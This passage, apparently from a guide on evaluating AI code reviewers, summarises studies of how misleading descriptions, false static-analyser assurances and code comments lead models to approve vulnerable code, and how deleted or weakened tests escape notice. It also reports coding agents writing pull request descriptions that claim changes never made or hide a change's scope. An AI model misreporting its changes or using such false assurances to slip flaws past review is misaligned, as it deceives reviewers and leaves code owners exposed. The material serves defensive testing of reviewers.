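The wording of the task had the most consistent effect, with every model finding more vulnerabilities in every language when given the alarming version. The author's standing and the earlier verdict sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. GPT 5.2 found more vulnerabilities in code attributed to the security engineer than in code attributed to the junior developer. It also found fewer when the prompt said that an earlier analysis had marked the code VULNERABLE. For Mistral, the effect of the blunt verdict was reversed, but the milder remark about checks had the expected effect. Shahriar and colleagues have no explanation for these reversals. A team can't assume that an alarming context will make its reviewer find more vulnerabilities.

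Changes in each direction need counting separately because they can cancel out. Claude's gap between the two authors on the C and C++ code is close to zero, but Claude missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the author was the security engineer and 15 only when the author was the junior developer.

Comparing each context with the neutral prompt shows where a gap comes from. The reminder that a breach could follow hardly changed recall, but the remark about avoiding delays cut it by an average of 25 points. LLaMA 3.3's recall fell from 52% to 11%, and GPT 5.2's from 90% to 69%. A team tired of false alarms might write a similar remark into its reviewer's instructions. With LLaMA 3.3, that would cut the false alarm rate from 49% to 7%, but the team would also lose most of the real findings.

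An explicit SAFE verdict also reduced recall more than a remark that the code had passed its checks. In five of the six models that reacted in the expected direction, the average shift from neutral was about 11 points for the explicit verdict and 4 for the remark. This matters for products that feed scanner results to the model, because "no findings" may mean only that the scanner has no pattern for the flaw.

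### Flagging more code without detecting more

A rise in recall may not be an improvement if the model also flags more of the repaired code. The counts below are invented and describe a model that reviews 100 vulnerable pieces of code and the repaired version of each.

| Context | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 40 | 36 | 53% |
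| Neutral | 60 | 56 | 52% |
| Alarming | 80 | 76 | 51% |
| Alarming, if it led to a closer reading | 80 | 56 | 59% |

Recall doubles when the context changes from reassuring to alarming. But the model flags 40 more repaired versions as well as 40 more vulnerable ones, so a flag is no more likely to be right than before. The model has only become more likely to flag code. If the alarming context had made it examine the code more closely, it would have found the extra vulnerabilities without flagging more repaired versions, as in the last row.

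The real results resemble the first three rows. Across the 48 combinations of model and wording tested on C and C++ code, each additional point of recall came with an average of 0.99 more points of false alarms. Precision stayed between about 49% and 55% when the researchers varied the author or the earlier verdict, and close to 50% in most conditions that varied the task. Compared with the neutral prompt, adding context raised recall by more than it raised false alarms in only 14 of the 48 combinations, and the largest net gain was under four points.

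In the earlier example of 1,000 ordinary changes, if an alarming instruction raised both the detection rate and the false-positive rate by five percentage points, the reviewer would catch one more vulnerability and block 49 more sound changes.

The models in this study already had low precision, though. With a neutral prompt, LLaMA 4 flagged 91% of the vulnerable versions and 91% of the repaired ones. Gemini separated them best, flagging 92% of the vulnerable versions and about 80% of the repaired ones. Li and colleagues found similar results when they showed models a function without its surrounding code. If a model can hardly tell two versions apart, changing the context can do little except shift both rates together. The flat precision is therefore good evidence that context didn't help these models, but it doesn't show how context would affect an agentic reviewer that can tell the versions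 apart.

A failed scan is a good reason to look harder at a piece of code, and perhaps a beginner's authorship is too. But Shahriar and colleagues argue that looking harder at sound code should turn up nothing, yet with such context false alarms rose almost as much as recall. They add that reassuring context made models miss vulnerabilities they had found without it.

This reply isn't quite conclusive. The earlier verdict in the experiment carried no information because it was the same for both versions, but nothing in the models' input showed this. In a real project, code that fails a scan is more likely to be faulty, so a careful reader who was unsure about the code might reasonably flag more of it. Even so, a team that already has the scanner's report wants a judgment of the code that could show the scanner is wrong, and it gains little from a reviewer that repeats the report.

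A model can flag vulnerable code for the wrong reason. GPT 5.2 approved nine vulnerable pieces of code both in the neutral context and when they were attributed to the junior developer, but flagged them when they were attributed to the security engineer. Its explanation identified the actual vulnerability in two of the nine, was partly right in two others and was wrong in five. One of those five crashes when its input contains two attributes with the same name, because the code asserts that names are unique without checking them first. GPT 5.2 instead reported a dangling pointer that doesn't exist.

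Some classes of vulnerability were more affected than others. Two of the researchers sorted the 14 most common classes into those that a reader can recognise from a visible pattern and those that require following values or program states. The author's standing changed recall by an average of 17 points for the classes that need reasoning and 9 points for the rest. The earlier verdict changed it by 17 and 10 points, while the remark about avoiding delays lowered it by nearly the same amount in both groups. Division by zero, use of memory after its release, and assertions that an attacker can trigger were the most sensitive to the author's name, and releasing the same memory twice was the least.

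This is probably because a model's verdict is less certain when a flaw has no obvious sign, so a small change in context is enough to alter it. The 14 classes don't include authorization bypass, the flaw in the invented pull request. But recognising that flaw requires knowing what the middleware checks, so a team should include it in its test cases and expect the verdict to be sensitive to context.

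### Descriptions that don't match the diff

So far, the text around the code has been equally accurate for both versions. But a description can also be plainly wrong about the change. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. Their software compared each description's length with the size of the change, the file types it mentioned with those the agent had changed, and its language with the kind of task. By this measure, 1.7% of the pull requests had a badly mismatched description.

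The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the measure detected only 55% of the clear mismatches in a sample the researchers labelled by hand. The rate varied between agents, from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

The researchers then classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% were placeholders or stock phrases. Understatement is the most worrying for a security reviewer, because if the description leaves out a deleted check, nobody has a reason to look for it. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares agents with human programmers and finds that agents describe single commits precisely but are less good at summarising whole pull requests, which are the descriptions reviewers read.

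A reviewer could in principle catch these errors, since it has both the description and the diff. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *CodeFuse-CommitEval* to measure whether models can. They started with 50,000 commits from Apache projects and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the messages in one of seven ways, choosing only alterations that suited the message. Claude then wrote a fresh message from the diff alone, and the researchers kept an altered message only if the fresh one agreed with the original and disagreed with the alteration. This left 19,967 mismatched messages and 32,160 matching ones. The researchers read 100 examples of each type of alteration and found that 694 of the 700 were real mismatches.

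Six open-weight models then judged whether each message fitted its diff. For each of the seven kinds of mismatch, the table gives an example message for the invented pull request and the lowest and highest share that any model caught with the plain prompt.

| What is wrong | Example | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | "Simplify `reports/upload.py`" | 32% | 91% |
| Component | "Simplify the billing module" | 23% | 92% |
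| Function | "Simplify `list_reports`" | 18% | 83% |
| Operation | "Add a project check to report download" | 26% | 82% |
| An invented change | "Simplify report download and add caching" | 17% | 96% |
| An omitted change | "Remove a test" | 26% | 85% |
| Purpose | "Remove a check to make downloads faster" | 16% | 67% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, has the lowest score in every row. A wrong file name is easy to catch because the right one appears in the diff, but the purpose of a change often doesn't. In one case, the diff removed a debugging hook that could make a function report zero bytes, and the altered message gave improved monitoring as the reason. The real reason was to fix a bug the hook had caused. The models accepted the message, and a human reader with only the diff might well have done the same.

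The paper's summary seems to have swapped two figures. According to the summary, the models caught 86% of the mismatches and correctly accepted 64% of the matching messages. But the paper's results for the seven kinds of mismatch, weighted by the number of cases, average 64% across the models. If the figures were swapped, the models caught about 64% of the mismatches and wrongly questioned about 14% of the matching messages. The commits that all six models got wrong also support this, since 1,272 of them had mismatched messages and only 235 had matching ones.

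Detections and false alarms again rose and fell together when the prompt changed. With the plain prompt, Kimi K2 caught 85% of the mismatches and flagged 17% of the matching messages. Prescribing a step-by-step check raised those figures to 92% and 22%, while giving two worked examples instead lowered them to 78% and 9%.

These rates are too poor for a check that blocks changes by itself. gpt-oss-20B, the most accurate of the six with the plain prompt, caught 80% of the mismatches but also flagged 11% of the matching messages. If those rates held for pull requests, and 17 descriptions in 1,000 were wrong, it would flag about 14 of them along with 107 correct ones. Comparing the description with the diff is more useful for deciding when to question the author. It also can't replace a security review, because a vulnerable change can have an accurate description, such as "Remove the project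 check from report download" for the invented diff.

### Reviewing the diff before the description

The most direct remedy is to withhold the text that might sway the reviewer. In *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that persuasive metadata led two widely used reviewers, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, to approve known vulnerabilities in 32 of 33 cases. Withholding the description restored detection in 16 of those 32 cases, and also withholding the commit messages and code comments raised that to 28.

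Those are large gains, but every change in the experiment was vulnerable, so the results can't show how many sound changes the reviewers would have blocked without a description. That number could be considerable, because reviewers also use the description to judge whether the code does what was intended. Suppose a company decides that members of any project may read all of its reports, and a programmer therefore removes the project check. A reviewer without the description will probably object, even though the change does what the company wants.

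The description can also reveal a flaw that the diff alone does not show. For example, code that lets every member delete reports looks like an ordinary new feature unless the reviewer knows from the description that only administrators may delete them.

Reviewing in two passes keeps much of the benefit of both hiding the description and showing it. In the first pass, the reviewer gets the diff and the rest of the repository, but no title, description, commit messages, branch name or author, and records its security findings. In the second, it gets the description and checks whether the code does what the author intended. Shahriar and colleagues suggest a similar division but did not test it. They also point out that author and branch names add little to a review, so a team loses almost nothing by removing them, even if it keeps the description.

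The order helps only if the later pass can't quietly delete the earlier findings. A sensible rule is to keep a security finding until the reviewer can point to code that addresses it, or to a decision by someone with the authority to make it. In the example, the author's claim that the project check is redundant wouldn't justify withdrawing the finding that it is missing, but the company's permission rule would, provided the rule comes from outside the pull request.

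An agentic reviewer can find metadata that was left out of its prompt by running `git log` to read the commit messages or, if it has network access, by opening the pull request's page. To hide the metadata during the first pass, the team can combine the commits into one with a neutral message, rename the branch, and block access to the page. Comments in the code are harder to remove because some record facts that the reviewer needs.

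The team can't withhold its own instruction from the reviewer, so it should keep the wording fixed and repeat the baseline after any edit. It should also run the paired test with and without the description, and include some correct changes that deliberately alter permissions. These are the changes most likely to cause false alarms when the reviewer can't see the reason for them, so a test set containing only cleanups would understate the false alarms caused by withholding the description.

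## Test whether the reviewer checks claims that the code is safe

A reviewer can verify a specific claim, such as "this length is checked on every path", by finding each place where the program uses the length and seeing whether a check comes before it. If the claim is false and the reviewer repeats it, the reviewer either didn't look or misread what it found. An author's name or a scanner's "passed" result can make a reviewer more or less willing to object, but neither gives it anything specific to look up in the code.

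Claims that code is safe can be false without anyone meaning to deceive. Gong and colleagues found that coding agents sometimes describe changes they never made. If an agent says it added a bounds check but didn't, the reviewer receives a false assurance along with the code. A static analyser can also wrongly report that a check exists or that one is missing.

### The same functions with true and false notes

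Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models handle both kinds of error in *Trusting the Tool*. They used 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of security fixes, and ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four companies. In each audit, a model read one function, reasoned step by step, and gave a verdict of VULNERABLE or SAFE.

Most audits also included notes from a static analyser that the researchers had written. The analyser lists risky operations, such as array accesses and divisions. For each one, it gives the conditions that hold on every path to that operation and anything the function fails to guarantee. The researchers knew which lines each fix had changed, so they could vary the notes in six ways without changing the code.

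| Notes | Content |
|---|---|
| None | The function alone |
| All, true | Everything the analyser reported, up to twelve operations |
| Relevant, true | Only operations that the fix concerns |
| Irrelevant, true | Only warnings about other operations |
| False assurance | For vulnerable versions, an invented guarantee that the missing check exists |
| False alarm | For repaired versions, a warning that an existing check is missing or doesn't protect the operation |

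Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points in both of the configurations tested this way, and the 95% interval for one of them, deepseek-chat, ran from −3 to +7 points. Limiting the notes to relevant operations gave gains of 6 and 4 points, which could also be chance. This may be because an analyser has little to correct. In a preliminary experiment, none of the 337 statements deepseek-chat made about the structure of short Python programs was wrong.

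False notes had larger effects. The table shows the percentage of functions judged correctly for the first four configurations. Each comparison uses true and false notes about the same operations.

| Model | Vulnerable, true notes | Vulnerable, false assurance | Repaired, true notes | Repaired, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75 | 64 | 67 | 79 |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87 | 90 | 37 | 55 |
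| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97 | 83 | 29 | 32 |
| qwen-plus | 88 | 87 | 31 | 39 |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had found with true notes, and found only one that it had missed with true notes. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was similar, but it was measured on 29 functions and isn't significant. Among seven models tested later, the share of vulnerable functions found fell by 19 percentage points for both glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they raised it in two.

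Accuracy can hide this effect in a model that flags nearly everything, because a false alarm can't push it much further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim:

```text
assurance shift = share of vulnerable versions judged SAFE with false assurances
                - the same share with true notes
alarm shift     = share of repaired versions judged VULNERABLE with false alarms
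                - the same share with true notes
asymmetry       = assurance shift - alarm shift
```

If false notes only made a model more or less likely to flag code, as general cues mostly did in the experiments by Shahriar and colleagues, the two shifts would be about equal and the asymmetry near zero. In the seven later models, false assurances moved verdicts towards SAFE by an average of 0.11, while false alarms moved them away from VULNERABLE by 0.06. The mean asymmetry was 0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive in six of the seven models. Liu and Gao fixed their hypothesis and analysis before running these models, but published the record of this only afterwards.

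Comparing false assurances with true notes somewhat overstates the harm of the false assurances. On a vulnerable function, the relevant true notes include a correct warning about the missing check, so the false version both removes that warning and adds a false guarantee. Relevant true notes raised deepseek-chat's detection by about 6 points over no notes, so false assurances probably lowered it by nearer 5 points than 11 compared with no notes. A team that repeats the test should include a condition without notes, to separate the harm of a false claim from the loss of a useful warning.

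### Why a false alarm gets checked

One of the pairs comes from gpac, a multimedia program. The function reads a number, `pps_id`, from a video file and uses it as a position in a table. Simplified, the vulnerable version looks like this:

```c
10   pps_id = read_number(file);
11   if (pps_id > 255)
12       return -1;
13   entry = &table[pps_id];
```

Line 11 rejects numbers that are too large but lets negative ones through, so a crafted file can make the program use memory before the start of the table. The repaired version also tests for `pps_id < 0` on line 11.

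For the vulnerable version, the false assurance was "pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)". Line 12 contains only `return -1;`, so a model that read it and the line above would see the error. But the note also gives the model a reason not to check this access further. Liu and Gao found that models often restated an assurance as fact and moved on to other operations.

The matching false alarm for the repaired version would be that nothing stops `pps_id` from being negative. To assess that warning, a model has to read the access and the lines before it, where it finds the test for negative numbers. That test gives the model grounds to dismiss the warning and is also evidence that the access is safe. This would explain why false alarms led some models to clear more of the repaired functions.

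The models' answers fit this account. By a conservative automatic count, deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers to false alarms but in only 28% of its answers to false assurances. Not every model showed this pattern. Qwen-plus disputed the notes in 36% of its answers to false alarms and 45% of its answers to false assurances.

False assurances might also be harder to disprove, because a reviewer can point to one line to show that a check exists but must read the whole path to show that it is missing. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check every claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually find the error when told to look. The difficulty may still matter somewhat, since among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim about 48 of the repaired functions but only 36 of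 the vulnerable ones.

Liu and Gao can't rule out other causes. For example, models trained to be agreeable might accept statements that reduce their work more readily than statements that add to it.

### Instructions in the prompt and checks outside it

The researchers then tried to make models check claims that code is safe as carefully as warnings that it is vulnerable. They compared the remedies on several separate sets of functions. The table shows how much each remedy changed the share of vulnerable functions detected when the notes contained false assurances. All rows except the last are for deepseek-chat.

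| Remedy | Functions used | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | Original study | +11 |
| Reword each assurance as a claim "to verify" | Original study | +18 |
| Reword each assurance as a claim "to verify" | New functions | +8 |
| Audit without notes first, then reconsider with them | Development | +5 |
| Check claims in a separate call and withhold refuted ones | Development | +6 |
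| Check claims in a separate call and show refuted ones | Development | +13 |
| Check claims in a separate call and show refuted ones | Final test | +12 |
| Check claims in a separate call and show refuted ones, qwen-plus | Final test | +6 |

With the assurances reworded, the reviewer detected 16 more vulnerable functions and missed only one that it had caught before. On new functions, it gained ten detections and lost five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liu and Gao overestimated the benefit at first because they had picked the best of four prompts on the same 83 functions they used to score it. A team that tries several instructions on its test cases and keeps the best one will make the same mistake unless it holds some cases back for the final score.

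Two other changes to the notes didn't help. Printing the cited line next to the claim made no difference when the assurances were false, even though that line contradicted the claim. Removing all the assurances lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

Checking the claims in a separate call held up better in the final test, which used 300 pairs the researchers hadn't used before. It raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66%, a gain of 12 points (95% interval 5 to 19). Accuracy with true notes didn't change. For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84%, but the interval for the gain ran from −1 to +13 points, so it could be chance. With true notes, its detection fell by 5 points, which could also be chance.

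The 12-point gain is larger than the loss it was meant to repair, since false assurances had lowered deepseek-chat's detection on these functions by only about 6 points compared with true notes. This is probably because every false assurance was about the missing check. Once the separate call refutes the claim that `pps_id >= 0` is checked, the reviewer has almost been told what the bug is. That would also explain why showing the refuted claims worked better than withholding them. Refuting a false claim about an unrelated operation wouldn't give the reviewer this hint, but an author who explains away a removed check makes a claim about the location of the bug.

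### How to run a separate check

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) traces this principle to work in the 1990s on proof-carrying code, in which an untrusted program arrives with a proof that the recipient's computer can check. Pull request descriptions come with no such proof, so the team has to gather the evidence itself. The procedure below follows Liu and Gao's, except for steps 1 and 4 and the access to other files in step 2, which adapt it to pull requests.

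1. Collect every claim that the code is safe from the description, commit messages, code comments and scanner reports. Split compound claims, and note which operation each one concerns.
2. Start a new model call with the claims and the code. Ask it only to check the claims, without judging the change as a whole, and let it open other files if the claims refer to them.
3. Require one of three answers for each claim (confirmed, refuted or unclear) and a quotation of the line that decides it.
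4. Run an ordinary program to confirm that each quoted line exists. If it doesn't, change the answer to unclear.
5. Give the reviewer the confirmed claims, mark the unclear ones as unconfirmed, and list the refuted ones separately as contradicted by the code.
6. Repeat the paired test with true and false claims, and compare both detection and false alarms with the results before the change.

In the invented pull request, the author wrote that the middleware "already enforces project permissions on every /projects/ route". That sentence makes three claims, and the checker's answers depend on which files it can read.

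| Claim | With `download.py` alone | With the middleware too |
|---|---|---|
| The middleware runs on every `/projects/` route | Unclear | Unclear until the checker reads the route settings |
| It checks that the user belongs to the project in the address | Unclear | Confirmed |
| It checks that the report belongs to that project | Unclear | Refuted |

If the checker received the whole sentence as one claim, it might confirm the sentence based only on the membership check. Splitting the sentence exposes the false part. The author never stated the last claim, but removing the comparison is safe only if that claim or an equivalent one is true. The checker therefore needs to check both what the author wrote and any unstated claims the author's conclusion depends on.

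To check whether something is missing, running the code gives better evidence than a second reading. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* reports that reliable decisions about omissions required running the code or some other independent check. In the invented pull request, running the deleted test would settle the matter.

An ordinary program can do more of this work than just match quotations. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar eight-stage audit of a model's own reasoning. The audit uses model calls to look for assumptions that the code doesn't support, and fixed rules to detect problems such as an argument that depends on code that can never run.

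The separate call also makes mistakes. In Liu and Gao's experiment, it wrongly refuted only 2% of the true assurances but 45% of the true warnings. A list of "contradicted" claims could therefore include a real problem that a scanner had found. A cautious team could send only the assurances through the check and leave the warnings for the reviewer to investigate, though Liu and Gao didn't test that version.

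### Comments that had no significant effect

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and gave them to eight models with and without misleading comments. The comments cited earlier security reviews and invented ticket numbers, or claimed that controls elsewhere in the system protected the code.

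The comments hardly changed detection. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the vulnerabilities without comments and 94% with them. GPT-5.2 went from 93% to 92%, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 92%, and DeepSeek Chat rose from 89% to 93%. The three open-weight models found between 53% and 72% without comments, and adding them changed those rates by −1 to +5 points. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and more elaborate comments were no better at hiding the flaws.

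This doesn't rule out a small effect. If comments had caused five new misses in 100 programs and no new detections, the result would have fallen just short of significance. Ten would have been clearly significant, so the test could have detected a loss as large as the one Liu and Gao measured for deepseek-chat.

The designs differ in ways that could account for the rest:

| | Thornton | Liu and Gao |
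|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 invented programs, usually 15 to 60 lines | 916 pairs of real functions |
| False statement | Broad reassurance, often about controls outside the code | A claim about a particular operation, which the function itself disproves |
| Compared with | The same code without comments | True notes about the same operations |
| Repaired versions | None | One for each vulnerable function |
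| What counts as detection | The reply contains a keyword for the flaw | The verdict is VULNERABLE |

Thornton confirmed that static analysers could detect every vulnerability he used, and the commercial models found about nine in ten without help. Without notes, Deepseek-chat found only 45% of the vulnerable functions in Liu and Gao's main set, so its verdicts were probably easier to sway.

The keyword scoring may hide some harm. If a comment mentions SQL injection and the model repeats the phrase while calling the code safe, the reply could count as a detection. Thornton checked a sample of replies for this and found one case among 14 replies to the more elaborate comments, but 14 replies are too few to show how common it is.

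As in the tests of general cues, opposite changes partly cancelled out. With the comments, Llama 3.3 70B missed 12 vulnerabilities it had found without them and found 11 it had missed, though some of these changes may be random because each program ran only once in each condition. With the standard prompt, the commercial models together missed 14 vulnerabilities that they had found without comments. Three of those misses were of the same authorization flaw in a Java program.

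Thornton's results on remedies also need careful reading, because every program tested was vulnerable. Removing all comments lowered DeepSeek Chat's score from 93% back to 89%, its score on uncommented code. Giving models a static analyser's findings raised overall detection to 96.9% and corrected 27 of 57 misses, but a model that simply agreed with each finding would have scored perfectly. Liu and Gao included repaired functions in their test and found that true notes brought little improvement.

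*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) also found that comments simply stating that the code was safe mostly failed to mislead detectors. Comments making claims that couldn't be checked from the visible code did mislead them. Filtering out these comments worked better than instructing the model to distrust them.

### Functions without their surroundings

Both experiments showed the model a small piece of code on its own, the practice that Li and colleagues criticised. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) found that more than 90% of the functions in the most widely used datasets can't be judged vulnerable or safe without seeing more of the program. One example function divides by `num_splits`, which can crash the program unless every caller rules out zero.

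*Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gives a lower figure. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that 71.7% of 138 vulnerable functions required evidence from outside the function, most often from a function that the vulnerable one calls. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because Claude already had a summary of each defect and the functions came from a different collection.

*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that PrimeVul excludes fixes that changed several functions. This reduces the problem, but a fix within one function can still look like an optional precaution to a reader who doesn't know what the callers pass in.

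This casts more doubt on the absolute detection rates in *Trusting the Tool* than on its comparison of true and false notes. The function is the same with both kinds of note, so missing context alone can't explain why the verdicts changed. A reviewer can also disprove the false assurances by reading the function, even where the function alone doesn't show whether the whole program is safe.

Authors' claims in pull requests are often harder to check because the evidence is in another file, so Liu and Gao suggest that their experiment may understate how far models defer to real errors. They didn't test agentic reviewers, which could open that file, and they ran nine of the eleven configurations without extended reasoning.

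A reviewer that must give a yes-or-no verdict has to guess when the deciding evidence is out of reach. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) instead reports potential vulnerabilities that may or may not be real, depending on the surrounding code. For the division example, such a finding could read "crashes if a caller passes zero for `num_splits`", so a colleague or an agentic reviewer would know to examine the callers next. A claim of safety can also include the condition it depends on. "Safe only if the middleware compares the report's project with the project in the address" would direct the reader of the invented pull request to the three lines that disprove the claim of safety.

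## Test whether the reviewer notices deleted tests and removed checks

The flaw in the invented pull request is that it deletes two lines from `download_report`. Every statement left in the function does what it should, so a reviewer that only looks for mistakes in the remaining code will approve the change, even if it ignores the author's claim about the middleware.

Such a gap is easier to notice when the diff shows what was removed. The diff of the invented pull request still shows the deleted ownership check, so the reviewer only needs to work out what the check was for.

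A check that nobody wrote leaves no such trace. Suppose another pull request adds previews of reports:

```diff
+def preview_report(request, project_id, report_id):
+    report = Report.get(report_id)
+    return render_preview(report)
```

This function has the same flaw, since a member of project 7 can preview report 120. But the diff deletes no lines, and the missing comparison appears nowhere in it. The reviewer needs to know that such functions require the comparison, perhaps from having read `download_report`.

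Tests can also disappear, or stay in place and stop testing anything useful. The author of the invented pull request could have kept the refusal test and changed one number in it:

```diff
 def test_report_of_another_project_is_refused(client):
     client.login(member_of=7)
-    assert client.get("/projects/7/reports/120").status == 404
+    assert client.get("/projects/7/reports/99999").status == 404
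```

If report 99999 doesn't exist, the program returns "not found" with or without the ownership check. The test keeps its name and still passes, but it no longer covers other projects' reports. Marking the test as skipped or accepting either status would have the same effect.

A mock, which stands in for part of the program, can also weaken a test. If a mock of `Report.get` always returned "not found", the test would pass whatever `download_report` did. Mocks have many good uses, but coding agents seem to use them more than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that, among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

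A reviewer may handle one kind of gap well and miss another, so each needs its own paired test, again with a neutral description.

| Gap | Defective version | Sound version | What the review should point out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked removal | Deletes the ownership check | Moves the check into a helper | The comparison is gone |
| Check never written | Adds `preview_report` as above | Adds it with the comparison | The comparison is missing |
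| Deleted test | Deletes the only test of the ownership rule | Deletes one of two identical tests | Nothing tests the rule any more |
| Weakened test | Points the test at report 99999 | Points it at another report from project 12 | The test no longer covers the rule |

In the last two rows, the ownership check stays in place, so the program isn't vulnerable yet. The harm comes later, when someone deletes the check and every test still passes. Some products don't comment on missing tests by default, so the team should look at that setting before counting a missing comment as a miss.

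### A benchmark of missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models notice gaps in a text. It gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences, and diffs from GitHub pull requests. A short program that compares the two versions could solve every case.

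Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had the best F1 score on the diffs, 40.0%. It scored 72.7% on the poems and 96.0% on the number sequences. On the opposite task, finding lines that the researchers had inserted, the three models tested all scored at least 86.2% on the diffs. That comparison probably exaggerates how much harder it is to find missing lines than inserted ones, because the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset and stand out in a diff.

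Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate parts of a text to each other. Roughly, the model computes a "query", compares it with a "key" for each piece of text in the context, and draws most on the pieces whose keys match. A missing line has no key, so the query can't match it.

To test this idea, the researchers filled each gap with either the words "missing line" or a row of underscores. Marking the gaps raised three models' scores by a relative average of 35.7% across both markers and all three kinds of document. With the more effective marker, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning rose from 35.7% to 64.9% on the diffs. The improvement supports the hypothesis, but a score of 65% with every gap marked shows that attention to gaps can't be the whole problem.

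A later rerun suggests that a model can also score poorly by listing lines as missing when they are still there. Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Tasks*, repeated the benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4 while testing a format for describing experiments. On 887 diffs, the model found 99.9% of the missing lines, but only 28.8% of the lines it listed were really missing, for an F1 score of 44.7%. It listed an average of 13 lines per diff when fewer than four were missing. With a more general prompt, it listed 26, and its F1 score fell to 23.4%.

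Claude Sonnet 4 also scored 98.6% on the poems and 100% on the number sequences. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers split the work into batches after the first full run went badly, then repeated the batches that failed.

Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and results for newer models are hard to find. In June 2026, the leaderboard on the AbsenceBench website still covered 14 models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place, so a team can't use the benchmark to predict how a current reviewer will do.

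Even a current score wouldn't apply directly to code review. Fu and colleagues removed lines from the diff itself, so the missing text appeared only in the other copy. When a programmer deletes a line of code, the diff still shows it. The deleted line has keys the model can attend to and gives it more information than the words "missing line" would. A reviewer can still misjudge the deletion, for example by believing the author's reason for it, but that is a different failure from not noticing it.

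AbsenceBench is more relevant to a reviewer that must compare two full versions of a file, or one whose software cuts part of a long diff. A reviewer that receives only the new version has a harder task than the one in AbsenceBench, because it has no original for comparison.

### Checks that nobody wrote

The same is true of a check that never existed. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* includes 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve reported issues in Python projects. The projects' own tests, which GPT-5.4 hadn't seen, showed that 101 attempts were defective, and 76 of those left out something the solution needed.

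One of these patches was for Django, a framework for building websites. Django was supposed to reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of database query, so the patch checked whether the value was `not in (True, False)`. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 still got through. The patch changed the right part of the program and included its own test, so a reader could easily think it was complete.

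Reviewers that saw only the patch missed most of these omissions. Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine in one set of cases, and GPT-4.1 had a detection rate of 27%. In a separate experiment, the researchers deleted one necessary branch from each of 15 correct patches. When they told the models what was missing, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 53% to 100%, and Llama's from 7% to 100%. The models could confirm an omission they were told about, but they were poor at finding it themselves.

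*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found something similar outside programming, when GPT-5.1 reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The model flagged wrongly included answers more often than correct ones. But it named missing answers no more often than expected from its false-alarm rate on complete lists.

Marking the gaps, as Fu and colleagues did, is no use here because someone would first have to know where they are. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes written by AI, recommends giving the model a list of things that ought to be present. For the invented program, the reviewer's standing instructions could include this item:

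```text
For every function that takes both a project number and a record number,
quote the line that checks that the record belongs to the project.
```

The reviewer can't find such a line to quote for `preview_report`, so the omission shows up as a failed search for a specific check. This approach works only for rules the team has written down. Permission rules are good candidates because the same few checks tend to recur throughout a program.

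Letting a model guess what might be missing is much less reliable. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, reviewers also received an organised summary of each patch, with the task's requirements and possible omissions that nobody had verified. On one set of 32 cases, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective patches but also 86% of the acceptable ones. On the other set of 122 cases, it rejected 69% of the defective patches and 62% of the acceptable ones. When it received the results of the projects' own tests instead, it judged all 122 correctly.

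A team reviewing a new function has no such tests, and the researchers present that result only as an upper limit. But when a pull request deletes a test, the decisive test is still in the previous version of the repository, and anyone can run it.

### How often pull requests delete tests

Human programmers seem to delete tests more often than coding agents do. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, studied 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026, comparing those of similar size within each project. If a pull request showed signs of a coding agent's involvement, the odds that it deleted tests were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high, depending on what else it changed, and the odds that it added tests were about 1.5 times as high.

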